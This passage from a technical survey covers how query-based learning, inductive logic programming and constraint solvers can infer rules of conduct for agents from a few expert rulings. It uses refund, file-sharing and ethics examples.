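The greedy strategy's loss is small here, and it is limited in general. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), proved that for N equally likely candidates, the strategy needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best plan. Adler and Heeringa reduced the factor to ln N + 1. With 1,024 candidates, the two factors are about 28 and 8. Dasgupta also constructed sets of candidates for which the ratio between the greedy strategy's question count and the best plan's grows with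 N, so no constant factor holds for all sets. Adler and Heeringa showed that, unless P = NP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot come arbitrarily close to the best plan.

The greedy strategy can do far worse when some candidates are much more probable than others. In one of Dasgupta's constructions, which has 201 candidates with probabilities ranging from 1/2 down to 1/2^101, the best plan takes fewer than three questions on average and the greedy strategy takes at least 50. Designers are unlikely to have such precise estimates, but the example is a reason to be cautious about the greedy strategy when the estimated probabilities are very unequal.

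Even the best plan may save few questions. Suppose the shop scores each request by a weighted sum of the item's price and the order's age, and approves requests above a cut-off. On a plot of price against age, the cut-off is a straight line. Dasgupta considers m points on a circle. A line can separate any one of them from the rest, so if the manager would refuse all m requests, the designer must ask about every one to confirm it. But most lines divide the points more evenly, and if every division is equally likely, the average number of questions grows only in proportion to log m.

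When the rules have too little structure, even the average number of questions is large. Dasgupta proves that if the manager approves exactly d of m cases, and every set of d cases is equally likely, then every strategy needs at least m/8 questions on average. This holds for any d from 2 to m/2.

### Sampling a committee of rules

The greedy strategy requires the designer to know how many candidates approve each case, but a version space is often too large to count. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed drawing a small committee of candidates at random and having the learner look for a case that half of them approve and half refuse. As the committee grows, the method comes closer to halving the version space with each question.

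A committee of two provides much of the benefit. For each incoming request, the designer draws two random candidates from the version space and consults the manager only if they disagree. If a share p of the candidates approves the request, two random candidates disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When all candidates are equally likely to be correct, this is also the average share of candidates that the manager's answer eliminates.

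Of the seven checklist rules that fit the original shop's log, three approve case A and one approves case D. A committee of two disagrees about A with probability 24/49 and about D with probability 12/49. It therefore selects A, the more useful question, twice as often as D, without anyone having to count the seven rules.

Seung and colleagues analysed the method for a single threshold and for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. The error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples when they are random, but eventually falls exponentially when the committee chooses them. In their perceptron results, however, a committee of two did only about as well as random examples until the learner had roughly one example per weight.

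The manager answers fewer questions because the computer searches for disputed cases. As the candidates become more accurate, they disagree less often, so the search takes longer. Seung and colleagues found that the search time is inversely proportional to the error. The longer search is acceptable for a shop with millions of unreviewed requests on file, where a ruling from the manager costs much more than a calculation.

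Taking questions from real requests also keeps them understandable. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) describes an attempt by Baum and Lang to train a handwriting classifier with questions that the algorithm constructed itself. Many of the images combined parts of characters into shapes that no one could recognise.

Using real requests also helps avoid another mistake. Suppose the shop has one refund deadline for domestic orders and another for foreign orders, and each kind is half of its business. A question about either deadline can halve the number of remaining pairs of deadlines. A designer who counts only eliminated pairs could ask about domestic orders repeatedly, and the agent would still make mistakes on foreign ones. Freund and colleagues use a problem like this to show that a question can be as informative as possible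 and still do little for accuracy. A committee that examines incoming requests will see both kinds of order.

Freund and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. After n questions, the learner stops once the committee has agreed on more than (1/ε) ln(π²(n + 1)²/(3δ)) consecutive cases, where ε is the acceptable error and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For an error of 1%, a risk of 5% and ten questions, the learner stops after 899 consecutive agreements.

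The analysis assumes that the answers contain no mistakes, that the intended rule is in the hypothesis space, and that the learner knows in advance how probable each rule is and can draw a random rule from the version space. If the hypothesis space is chosen carelessly, two random candidates from it can agree on thousands of requests and both be wrong.

### Testing a draft on random cases

A random test compares a complete draft with the manager's verdicts, so it can expose an error that all the candidates share. In Angluin's substitute for the equivalence query, the learner draws cases at random, obtains a verdict on each, and treats any disagreement with the draft as a counterexample. If the draft passes every test, the learner accepts it.

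For the i-th draft, the number of tests is

q_i = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉

where ε is the error the designer will tolerate, δ is the risk of accepting a draft with at least that error, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a draft is wrong on at least a share ε of cases, the probability that it passes q random tests is at most (1 − ε)^q. With q_i tests, this probability is at most δ/2^i. The i-dependent term is necessary because each new draft has another chance to pass by luck. The designer allots half of the total risk to the first draft, a quarter to the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ.

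For an error of 1% and 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The first draft needs 100 × (2.996 + 0.693), or 369 tests after rounding up. The second needs 439 and the tenth 993. L* needed 14 membership queries to learn the e-mail rule, but accepting its second draft this way would take another 439 rulings from the manager.

In return, the learner gives up exact identification. Its rule is probably approximately correct, a standard Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. This means the rule's error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

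This weaker standard can require far fewer questions. For single-case rules, Angluin shows that the number of random cases needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. With 20 features, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, about 3,400 cases are enough, compared with 1,048,575 questions for exact identification. If the approved combination appears among them, the learner has found the rule. Otherwise, it may choose any single-case rule whose approved combination has not appeared. That rule is probably wrong about the only request the manager would approve, but it still meets the standard because such requests are rare.

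Angluin defines the error of a draft as the total probability, under the distribution that supplies the tests, of the cases on which the draft differs from the intended rule. This measure leaves out how much harm a wrong verdict does. Suppose the refund agent wrongly sends money to a stranger's bank account on one type of request, which makes up one in 100,000 requests. The probability that 369 random tests include such a request is about 0.4%. An agent that handles a million requests a year would meet about ten of them. The designer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

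The guarantee also no longer holds if the mix of requests changes. Once people discover that the agent pays out to strangers' accounts, they may deliberately request such payments, and a type of request that was too rare to matter in the tests can become common. A draft that was wrong on less than 1% of last year's requests could then be wrong on most of next year's.

If the designer suspects that payments to new accounts are risky, they can sample those requests separately. A first draft that passes 369 of these tests has, with the same confidence, an error below 1% within that group. But the designer must already know which group to examine. Searching directly for a case on which two candidates differ does not depend on how often the case occurs. It can therefore find a dangerous request that random tests would almost certainly miss, as long as at least one candidate judges that request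 correctly.

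## Inductive logic programming and its questions, from 1981

The rules so far have depended on features of a single request, such as whether an order is recent, but many rules of conduct depend on relations, such as who owns a file or who manages whom. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that produces such rules from examples and background knowledge. Ehud Shapiro had built such a system by 1981, though Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) still called ILP a new discipline in *Inductive Logic Programming*.

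### A file-sharing agent with three rulings

Suppose a company's AI agent opens files for staff on request. Its background knowledge is a list of facts:

- Ana owns the budget file.
- Ben manages Ana, and Carla manages Ben.
- Dan assists Ana, and Eva manages Dan.
- Fred owns no files and does not manage or assist anyone.

The company's security officer has ruled that Ana and Ben may open the budget (two positive examples) and that Fred may not (a negative example).

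The learner also needs a language bias, a restriction on which rules it can write. Here every rule has the form "P may open F if…", where P is a person and F a file. The conditions must come from a list of five: P owns F, Q owns F, P manages Q, P assists Q, and Q may open F, where Q is some other person. A rule can include or omit each condition, which gives 2^5 = 32 rules. A specification is any set of these rules, and it approves a request if at least one of its rules does. There are 2^32 such sets, or about 4.3 billion. Four of those that fit the three rulings are:

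- H1: the owner may open the file, and so may the owner's direct manager.
- H2: the owner may open it, and so may anyone who manages a person who may open it.
- H3: the owner may open it, and so may anyone who manages somebody.
- H4: H2 applies, and anyone who assists a person who may open the file may open it too.

H2 and H4 refer to their own verdicts, which is how one short rule can cover a chain of managers of any length.

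| Case | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| Dan | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Eva | refuse | refuse | approve | approve |

Asking about Eva splits the four candidates into two pairs, H1 with H2 and H3 with H4. Asking about Carla then separates H1 from H2, and asking about Dan separates H3 from H4, so two questions are enough if the second depends on the first answer. A narrowing suite fixed in advance needs all three cases, because no two of them distinguish all four candidates.

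### Shapiro's conjectures and refutations

Shapiro based the algorithm in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by conjectures and refutations. He implemented it as the Model Inference System in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules.

The system starts with the most general rule possible and revises its set of rules as it reads rulings one at a time. If the rules allow a case that the officer refused, at least one of them is wrong, and the system finds and discards it. If they don't allow a case that the officer approved, the system adds a more specific version of a rule it has discarded. After each repair, it checks the earlier rulings again. If the officer means H2, a run could go as follows.

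| Ruling | Mistake in the current rules | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fred, refuse | "Anyone may open any file" approves him | Discard that rule |
| Ana, approve | No rule approves her | Add "P owns F" |
| Ben, approve | No rule approves him | Add "P manages Q" |
| Eva, refuse | "P manages Q" approves her | Discard it and, to cover Ben again, add "P manages Q and Q owns F" |
| Carla, approve | No rule approves her | Add "P manages Q and Q may open F" |

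The final rules give the same verdicts as H2. Shapiro showed that the algorithm identifies the right rules in the limit, in Gold's sense, for a family of classes of rules. As with Gold's learner, the officer has no way of knowing that the run has finished.

The fourth repair was easy because a single rule had produced the wrong verdict, but often several rules contribute. For example, an agent that follows H4 would open the budget for Eva. It reaches that verdict in three steps: Ana may open the file because she owns it, so Dan may because he assists Ana, and so Eva may because she manages Dan. The officer objects to the conclusion about Eva, but the rule about managers, used in the last step, may be correct.

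Shapiro's method, contradiction backtracing, works back through the derivation by asking about the intermediate conclusions. The system asks whether Dan may open the budget, and the officer says no. The officer has already confirmed the previous conclusion, that Ana may open it. The rule about assistants therefore led from a true premise to a false conclusion, so the system discards it. If the officer had said that Dan may open the budget, the rule about managers would have been at fault.

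The question about Dan excludes half of the 4.3 billion rule sets. Half of them contain the rule about assistants, and any rule set with that rule is wrong because it either fails to approve Ana or also approves Dan. Without the question, the designer would know only that the three rules in the derivation cannot all be right, which excludes one rule set in eight.

In his Yale thesis, which MIT Press published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983), Shapiro developed the tracing into a general way to find errors in programs. He called his strategy for long derivations "divide and query". In a chain of 16 steps, the system can ask whether the conclusion in the middle is true. A false conclusion means an error in the first half, and a true one means an error in the second. Repeating this finds a faulty step in four questions, compared with up to 15 if the system works back one step at a time.

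The method works only if whoever answers the questions can judge the program's intermediate conclusions. An officer knows whether Dan may open a file, but could hardly judge a quantity that exists only inside the program.

Some recent systems trace failures without asking anyone. *Inductive Logic Programming as Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Morel, 2023) describes Popper, which proposes a complete rule set, tests it on the examples, and turns each failure into a constraint that excludes related rule sets. Another system in the survey, ProSynth, works out which rules together produced a wrong approval and excludes every set that contains them all. In Eva's case, that excludes the one in eight. These systems can process thousands of failures without taking up the officer's time, but they have only the examples they were given at the start.

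### Questions about rules and objects

CIGOL, which Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine presented in 1988, was one of two interactive systems that followed Shapiro's. It proposes general rules and asks the user whether they are true. It can also invent a concept that makes several rules shorter, and then asks the user to name or reject it. Like Angluin's subset queries, these questions cover many cases at once, so the user may overlook an exception. For example, an officer might accept "anyone who manages somebody may open the file" without thinking of Eva.

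CLINT, which Luc De Raedt and Maurice Bruynooghe developed around 1990, constructs its own cases and prompts the user for a verdict on each. It has a series of increasingly expressive rule languages and moves to the next when no rule in the current one fits the answers. The user does not have to choose the right language bias at the start, although the series still limits which rules it can learn.

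An officer who rejects a case usually knows why, but a yes/no verdict conveys little of that knowledge. Selman and Fern, in *Learning First-Order Definite Theories via Object-Based Queries*, studied two questions that get more of it from the officer. The first is which objects in an example matter. The record of Ben's request might mention 20 people and files, and a learner that can ask only for verdicts must test them one at a time, as Angluin's algorithm does with features. An officer who is asked which objects matter could name Ben, Ana and the budget.

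The second question, called a pairing query, is how the objects in two examples correspond. Suppose Gita may open Hugo's report because she manages him. The officer matches Gita with Ben, Hugo with Ana, and the report with the budget. The learner keeps only the facts that hold in both examples, so if Ben and Ana share an office but Gita and Hugo do not, it discards that fact. Without the officer's help, the learner has to try different matches and ask for a verdict on each result. Three objects can be matched with three others in six ways, and ten with ten in more than 3.6 million.

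Selman and Fern prove that a basic algorithm without these questions needs at most |P|mk^a equivalence queries and |P|mk^a(n + mk^k) membership queries, where |P| is the number of relations, a is the largest number of objects that one relation connects, m is the number of rules, k is the largest number of variables in a rule, and n is the largest number of objects in an example. For H2, with four relations, two rules, three variables and up to 20 objects per example, the bounds are 72 equivalence queries and 5,328 membership queries. The algorithm uses up to 1,440 of the membership queries to find the relevant objects and the rest to match them. Asking about relevant objects greatly reduces the number of membership queries, and pairing queries can eliminate membership queries entirely.

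Selman and Fern do not expect these worst-case results about an ideal answerer to apply directly in practice. They replace the equivalence query with a check against a large set of examples that someone still has to label.

### Generating tests by learning rival programs

A tester without an exact specification can often still judge whether a program's output is right, provided there are not too many outputs to check. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996), Bergadano and Gunetti used ILP to choose which inputs to try. Given a set of alternative programs, they call a test set adequate if it includes, for each alternative that behaves differently from the program under test, an input on which the two differ. If a correct program is among the alternatives, an adequate test set therefore exposes any error.

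Their method starts with no tests. The learner constructs an alternative that agrees with the program on every test so far, and the computer searches for an input on which the two differ. If it finds one, that input becomes a new test. If the two programs are equivalent, the method sets the alternative aside. It stops when the learner can't find another alternative that fits the tests.

In one demonstration, the program merges two sorted lists. An element in both lists should appear once in the result, but the program repeats it. The run went as follows.

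| Alternative that fits the tests so far | Input that separates it from the program |
|---|---|
| A program with no rules | [] and [] |
| Return the first list | [] and [1] |
| Return the second list | [1] and [] |
| Return either list if it is not empty | [1] and [2] |
| Put the second list after the first | [2] and [1] |
| Take the smaller element first, with no rule for equal ones | [1] and [1] |

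The learner added a seventh input, [] and [2], while building a rule. The program returns [1, 1] on the last input in the table, so a tester who expects [1] can see the mistake.

The alternatives used 18 possible conditions, which allow 2^18 = 262,144 rules and 2^262,144 programs. Seven tests are enough because the method already has the program and only needs to separate it from the rest. Seven tests could never identify an unknown program among so many that behave differently. In Goldman and Kearns's terms, these tests are a teaching sequence for the program.

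A harder demonstration used a faulty program that inserts an element into a balanced search tree. The program's 23 conditions gave about 8.4 million possible rules, and the method produced 15 tests, most of which revealed errors. Bergadano and Gunetti point out that the tester might miss the error in the second test, where the program returns a correctly balanced tree but a wrong value for whether the tree has grown taller. A discriminating test like this is of little use if the tester checks only the tree.

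During this run the learner also needed the program's output on 15 other inputs, which it got by running the program. It could therefore learn one rule at a time, without searching through whole programs. Bergadano and Gunetti write that their learner is practical only because it can rely on the program in this way. A designer who used the same method to find out what a manager intends would have to ask the manager about all 30 cases.

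The guarantee also requires a way to tell whether two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general. For the tree program, the computer treated two programs as equivalent if they gave the same outputs on trees up to height three.

### Choosing experiments by cost

The Robot Scientist ran experiments on yeast to work out which gene controls which step in making certain amino acids. Bryant and colleagues described its reasoning system, ASE-Progol, in 2001, and King and colleagues reported results from the complete laboratory robot in 2004. The system's background knowledge was a logical model of how yeast makes these amino acids. In each experiment, it gave particular nutrients to a strain that lacked one gene and observed whether the yeast grew. It then eliminated any hypothesis that predicted the wrong result.

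The nutrients differ greatly in price, so the experiment that splits the hypotheses most evenly is not always the best choice. The system estimated the total cost of finishing the investigation if it started with a given experiment t. In simplified form, the estimate is

C_t + C̄ × (p × J₁ + (1 − p) × J₀)

where C_t is the cost of the experiment, C̄ the average cost of the other experiments, and p the probability of growth. J₁ and J₀ are estimates of how many more experiments the system will need if the yeast grows or does not. With N equally probable hypotheses left, the estimate is about log2 N.

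For example, with eight equally probable hypotheses, one experiment might cost £10 and split them four to four, while another costs £1 and separates one hypothesis from the other seven. If later experiments cost £10 on average, the estimated totals are £30 and about £26, so the system should start with the cheaper experiment. If they cost £30, the totals are £70 and about £75, so it should start with the even split.

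Bryant and colleagues compared this strategy with two others in simulation. Choosing experiments at random cost about 100,000 times as much in chemicals to reach an accuracy of around 88%. Always choosing the cheapest experiment cost less than ASE-Progol but took ten days to reach 80% accuracy, compared with six for random choice and four for ASE-Progol. In the laboratory, King and colleagues found that the system's strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as random choice. It also did about as well as people who chose the experiments themselves.

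A designer has a similar choice if the manager can decide some cases at a glance but needs a lawyer's opinion on others. The formula can account for that difference, but the designer has to supply the costs and probabilities.

### Learning rules of conduct from cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, applied ILP to medical ethics. Their system MedEthEx, which they built with Chris Armen in 2005, covers cases where a patient has refused a recommended treatment and the care worker can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Ethicists describe each case by how far either action satisfies or violates three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm, and to do good. The system learns a relation that determines when one action takes precedence over the other (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020, *Logic Programming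 and Machine Ethics*).

MedEthEx learned from four cases that the care worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or severely neglect the patient's good. The scheme allowed 18 cases of this kind, and the Andersons reported that the rule also gave the verdict ethicists agreed on in the other 14. The ethicists could check every case because there were so few, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

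GenEth (2014), a more general system, builds its set of cases through a dialogue with an ethicist. If the ethicist gives different verdicts on two cases with the same description, GenEth prompts the ethicist for a further feature that distinguishes them. The Andersons tested the principles it learned by putting 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains to five ethicists. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist and some of the questions came from the training cases, which weakens this evidence.

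In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi wanted a customer-service chatbot to learn which replies are unethical. Company codes call for honesty or empathy but don't explain what these require in a particular conversation. A trainer therefore gives the system example replies, with facts about each and a verdict on it. Their illustration has six cases. A dash means the facts do not mention the feature.

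| Case | Lacks supporting evidence | Exploits emotions | Spreads a false belief | Trainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | – | – | unethical |
| 2 | no | – | – | acceptable |
| 3 | – | yes | yes | unethical |
| 4 | – | yes | no | acceptable |
| 5 | – | no | no | acceptable |
| 6 | – | yes | yes | unethical |

After the first case, the system's rule was that every answer is unethical. After the second, it narrowed the rule to answers that lack supporting evidence. By the fourth, it had added a second rule, that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

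The six cases fit a narrower version of the second rule equally well, in which a reply is unethical only if it both spreads a false belief and exploits emotions, because both replies that spread a false belief also exploited emotions. To separate the two versions, the trainer would have to judge a reply that spreads a false belief without exploiting emotions, but the system never prompts for one.

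In case 4, the trainer accepted a reply described as exploiting emotions, although Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to evoke fear or sadness in order to manipulate customers. The learned rules therefore permit such replies as long as they have evidence and spread no false belief. Perhaps the trainer had a harmless appeal to emotion in mind, and the description was too coarse to show it. A second judge might have noticed the problem, but the illustration has only one trainer. Dyoub and colleagues left a test in real conversations for later.

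The mistake is at least easy to find, because anyone can read the two rules. Dyoub and colleagues (2020) give this readability as a main reason to prefer ILP to statistical learning in ethics, along with ILP's ability to learn from few examples. They cite an experiment in which people who could not work out a relation from the data could apply the definition an ILP system had learned. They also recommend that ethicists approve any rules a system generates. Reading a rule can reveal that it permits too much, but the reader still has to think of the reply that it wrongly permits.

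### The shortest rule as a tie-break

When several rule sets fit, most ILP systems do not ask anyone to choose, and many return the shortest. Morel describes the assumption behind this as being that smaller programs generalise better and the smallest generalises best.

For the file-sharing agent, H3 is the shortest rule set that fits the three rulings. It uses two conditions in total, whereas H1 and H2 use three each and H4 uses five. But H3 lets every manager in the company open every file. The officer could rule it out by answering one question about Eva.

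Shortness might still be a good guide on average. Hocquette and Cropper (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, using more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including games, drug design and string editing. They extended Popper to find the best possible rule set under each of seven cost functions, which are ways to score a rule set on the training examples. Earlier comparisons had used systems that might miss the best rule set, so a poor result could have come from either the search or the cost function.

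Rule sets with the fewest training errors were right on 88% of new cases on average. When the system also chose the shortest of these, the average was 87%. Preferring short rules lowered accuracy by four percentage points in predicting the properties of Alzheimer's drugs and raised it by one in Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule. When the cost function gave priority to accepting every positive example, preferring short rules lowered accuracy by eight points on facts about sports teams that a program had collected from the web and raised it by three on string editing.

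The effect was statistically significant in artificial domains, which usually had a simple rule built in, but not in real-world ones. The preference for shorter rules also helped when there were fewer than ten positive examples. Designers who infer rules from rulings often have that few examples, so the shortest rule is a reasonable default when nobody is available to answer questions.

A third approach adds the number of errors to the length of the rules and minimises the total. Hocquette and Cropper found that it did best with more than 100 positive examples and badly with fewer than ten. The file-sharing agent, with only three rulings, shows why. Refusing everybody takes no rules and makes two errors, for a total of 2. Approving everybody takes one statement and makes one error, which also totals 2. H3 makes no errors, but its two conclusions and two conditions total 4. The method would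 therefore choose to refuse everybody or approve everybody.

A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary in the background knowledge. If that vocabulary already included the relation "is above in the chain of command", the rule about managers in H2 would not need to refer back to its own verdicts. A preference for short rules therefore favours rules that use the relations the author of the background knowledge chose to name.

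### Rules that the language cannot express

A tie-break chooses among the rules that the learner can write, and the language bias determines which rules those are. Without the condition "P assists Q", H4 is not in the hypothesis space. If H4 is what the officer means, the officer will approve Eva, which rules out H1 and H2 and leaves only H3, which wrongly refuses Dan. The designer will not discover this error, because H1, H2 and H3 all refuse Dan, so his case does not discriminate between them and nobody asks about it.

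In the chatbot illustration, Dyoub and colleagues let the system use only three conditions: no supporting evidence, a false belief, and the exploitation of emotions. They also list confidentiality among the codes a company might adopt. But with those conditions the system cannot learn that a reply is unethical because it reveals another customer's address, however many such replies the trainer condemns.

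A designer has good reasons to keep the language narrow. Bergadano and Gunetti reduced the possible rules for their tree program from about 8.4 million to 16,384 by assuming, for instance, that rules for inserting on the left never need the conditions for inserting on the right. The narrower space still contained a correct program, and learning took less time. Some systems use templates that fix the form of each rule. Morel calls this effective but says the choice of templates is often hard to justify.

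In the refund shop, rulings that fitted no candidate showed that the right rule was missing. CLINT and GenEth respond to such rulings, but a system that tolerates errors can hide the problem. In the comparison by Hocquette and Cropper, several cost functions allow some wrong verdicts on the training examples, because real data contain mistakes. If the officer approves Dan and no available rule can explain it, such a system may treat the ruling as a mistake and return H3 anyway. Before accepting the result, a designer should ask the officer again about the rulings it doesn't fit. If the officer stands by a ruling, the language probably lacks a condition.

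## Computing inputs on which specifications differ, 2010–2025

When there are a million candidates, or the rules involve prices and dates, finding a discriminating case is itself a computing problem. Since about 2010, researchers have used constraint solvers for it, which are programs that find values satisfying a set of conditions or establish that none exist.

### What a constraint solver does

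Suppose the refund agent knows each order's age in days and its price in pounds. One candidate rule approves orders that are at most 30 days old and cost at most £50. Another approves an order if its age and price add up to at most 80. The designer first uses the solver to search for an order that only the second rule approves, and it might return a 40-day-old order that cost £20.

The designer then searches for an order that the first rule approves and the second rejects. Any order that the first rule approves totals at most 30 + 50 = 80, so the second rule approves it too, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This result covers every possible order, whereas random tests would cover only the orders tried. If both searches had returned "unsatisfiable", the two rules would have been equivalent.

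Solvers can rule out many of the orders without trying each one. The simplest kind, a SAT solver, handles problems in which every unknown is either true or false. It sets some of the unknowns, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records the reason for the contradiction, which can exclude many similar combinations at once, as *Sciduction* (2012) explains. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers extend this approach to numbers and other kinds of data. No known method is fast on every problem, so a solver may run out of time without finding an answer.

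### Searching for a rival and an input together

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. If the description is a formal specification, a computer can answer the equivalence queries by checking each draft against it and returning an input on which the draft fails. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) developed a method that does not need such a specification. They applied it to malware with deliberately disguised code. An analyst can run such a program on any input and see the output, but cannot easily understand the code.

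The method builds programs from a library of components, such as addition. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, shows how to express this as a problem for a solver. The solver must find which line each component occupies and which lines supply its inputs. Some constraints ensure that the result is a valid program, with one component per line and inputs that come only from earlier lines. Others require the program to give the right output on every example. Any solution translates directly back into a program.

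Suppose the library holds one addition and one multiplication, and the disguised program turns 2 into 4. The loop could run as follows.

1. The solver finds a program that fits the example, x + x.
2. It searches for a second program that also turns 2 into 4, together with an input on which the two programs differ. It finds x × x and the input 3, for which the programs return 6 and 9.
3. The analyst runs the disguised program on 3. It returns 6, which rules out x × x.
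4. The solver searches for another rival that fits both examples. There is none, so the loop ends with x + x.

The second step solves for the rival candidate and the input together, so nobody has to list the candidates. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) describes the loop as an interaction between oracles, where one finds the distinguishing input and another supplies the correct output. Only the second oracle needs knowledge of what the program should do. For a refund policy, the manager would be that oracle.

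The last step serves as an equivalence query. The manager never has to judge a whole rule, because the solver establishes that all the remaining candidates behave the same way. But the result is correct only if the intended rule is in the hypothesis space.

According to *Sciduction*, an inadequate library can lead the solver to report that no program fits, or the loop to return a wrong program without warning. If the disguised program adds 2 to its input, it turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 5. No program in the small library does that, so the solver finds no fit. If the disguised program instead doubles inputs below 100 and returns 0 for all others, its outputs for 2 and 3 both match x + x, so the loop wrongly returns x + x.

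*Sciduction* reports that the method needed few rounds on real disguised code. The number of questions depends on what the program computes, not on how elaborately it is disguised. In one case, the original code multiplied a number by 45 through a confusing series of branches inside a loop, and the method reconstructed it as four short instructions in less than half a second.

### Choosing a better question

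The loop accepts any rival and any input that separates it from the current program, so it can ask far more questions than necessary. For example, if the checklist rules have 20 features and the manager's rule requires all 20, the solver might first pick a request with no features, then every request with one feature, then every request with two, and so on. Each refusal eliminates only one more rule, the one that requires exactly the features of that request. The manager would have to answer 1,048,575 questions, when 20 well-chosen requests would be enough.

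*Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples* criticises methods that pick pairs arbitrarily for this reason. Its algorithm, SPEX, starts from the strictest rule that fits and compares it with a rule that lacks just one of its conditions. When the conditions are independent, each question determines whether one of them belongs in the rule.

In *At the End of Synthesis*, Shriver, Elbaum and Stolee look for the input that best divides all the candidate programs. In their example, a data scientist wants to combine a table of San Francisco restaurants with a table of inspection results and remove restaurants that lack valid coordinates. After one example of the desired output, 4,418 programs fitted the example, but only two were correct. One restaurant in the example had a latitude of 0. A correct program removes it because of that latitude, but one of the wrong programs removed it by matching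 its exact longitude.

The method shuffles the values in the user's tables to make new inputs. It runs every candidate program on each input, groups the programs by output, and picks the input that produces the most groups. The user then supplies the right output, and only the programs that produced it remain. In the restaurant example, the first input divided the programs into 16 groups. The user's answer, an empty table, left 1,324 programs, and two further answers left 36 and then 2. The process took 443 seconds.

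The method then tried 100 more inputs without separating the last two programs, and stopped. This did not prove the programs equivalent, so the researchers read both and found that they did the same thing. The researchers had also experimented with constraints that describe a distinguishing input, but random shuffling was more efficient for such small tables.

Three answers could eliminate so many programs because each answer was a whole table, which takes more effort to give than a yes or no. Shriver and colleagues expected users to find it easier to work out the output for a given input than to invent a useful input, but they had not yet tested this. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, object that labelling inputs by hand can be cumbersome and error-prone, and they generate multiple-choice questions instead.

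Running every candidate is impractical when there are too many. In *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020) sample programs from the version space and use the sample to approximate greedy splitting. Their second algorithm requires fewer questions but accepts a bounded risk of choosing the wrong program. This is more useful when one candidate is far more probable than the rest. If all candidates are equally likely, stopping when two remain saves only one question and leaves a 50% chance of error.

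### When no single input will do

Suppose the manager has approved a full refund of £40 on a £40 item. Three conditions hold here and might belong to the rule: the item costs at most £50, the refund is at most £50, and the refund equals the price. To find out whether the price limit matters, the designer needs a case that violates only that condition. No such case exists, because a full refund on an item costing more than £50 would also be more than £50.

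SPEX uses the solver's failure to construct substitutes. When a set of constraints is unsatisfiable, many solvers can return a subset that already conflicts, known as an unsat core. Here the conflict involves all three conditions. The algorithm therefore violates the price limit together with each of the other two in turn, which gives two cases:

- A £40 refund on a £60 item violates the price limit and the requirement that the refund equal the price.
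- A £60 refund on a £60 item violates the price limit and the refund limit.

If the rule consists of conditions that must all hold and the manager approves either case, the rule includes neither of the two conditions that case violates, so one answer settles both. If the manager refuses both cases, the price limit must hold, because the rule includes either the limit itself or both of the other conditions, which together imply it.

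The number of questions depends on how the conditions overlap. *Optimal Learning of Specifications from Examples* proves that SPEX needs the fewest questions that can guarantee finding the right rule for the given conditions, provided the solver finds minimal unsatisfiable cores. In tests on stock-trading patterns and descriptions of data structures, SPEX needed significantly fewer questions than existing methods.

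### Test cases that a person can judge

A solver can return any case that satisfies its constraints, even one that could never occur or is hard to understand. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) addresses this by adding constraints. Its tool, LtlTalk, learns rules about the order of events for a robot in a simulated grid. The user types an instruction, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", and steers the robot through it once.

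A single approved example fits too many rules, including one that allows everything. LtlTalk therefore derives forbidden examples from two assumptions about the user. The first is that the user stops once the task is complete, so no earlier part of the demonstration would have been enough. The second is that the user does no unnecessary work, so if the robot picks up two items, picking up only one would not have been enough. If the user had the robot pick up the second item just to be tidy, LtlTalk would wrongly infer that the task required both.

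LtlTalk then generates a limited number of candidates, with a preference for short rules and rules whose terms match the typed instruction. In this example there were four:

- Pick up one red item at (7,4).
- Pick up one item of any colour there.
- Pick up every red item there.
- Cross wet ground, then pick up every red item there.

The solver constructs a grid and a robot's path through it on which the two highest-ranked candidates differ. The path must be possible, so the robot cannot walk through walls, and the solver keeps the path short and the grid simple. In one example, LtlTalk first showed the robot picking up a green item. The user rejected this, which eliminated the second candidate. LtlTalk then showed the robot picking up one of two red items without crossing wet ground. The user accepted this, which eliminated the last two. Most tasks in the evaluation took fewer than four interactions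 and less than 20 seconds.

### Generating the whole suite in advance

These methods cannot choose the next question until the previous one is answered. Cunha and Macedo instead generate a whole narrowing suite at once for N candidates, no two of which are equivalent. A narrowing suite is minimal if none has fewer cases.

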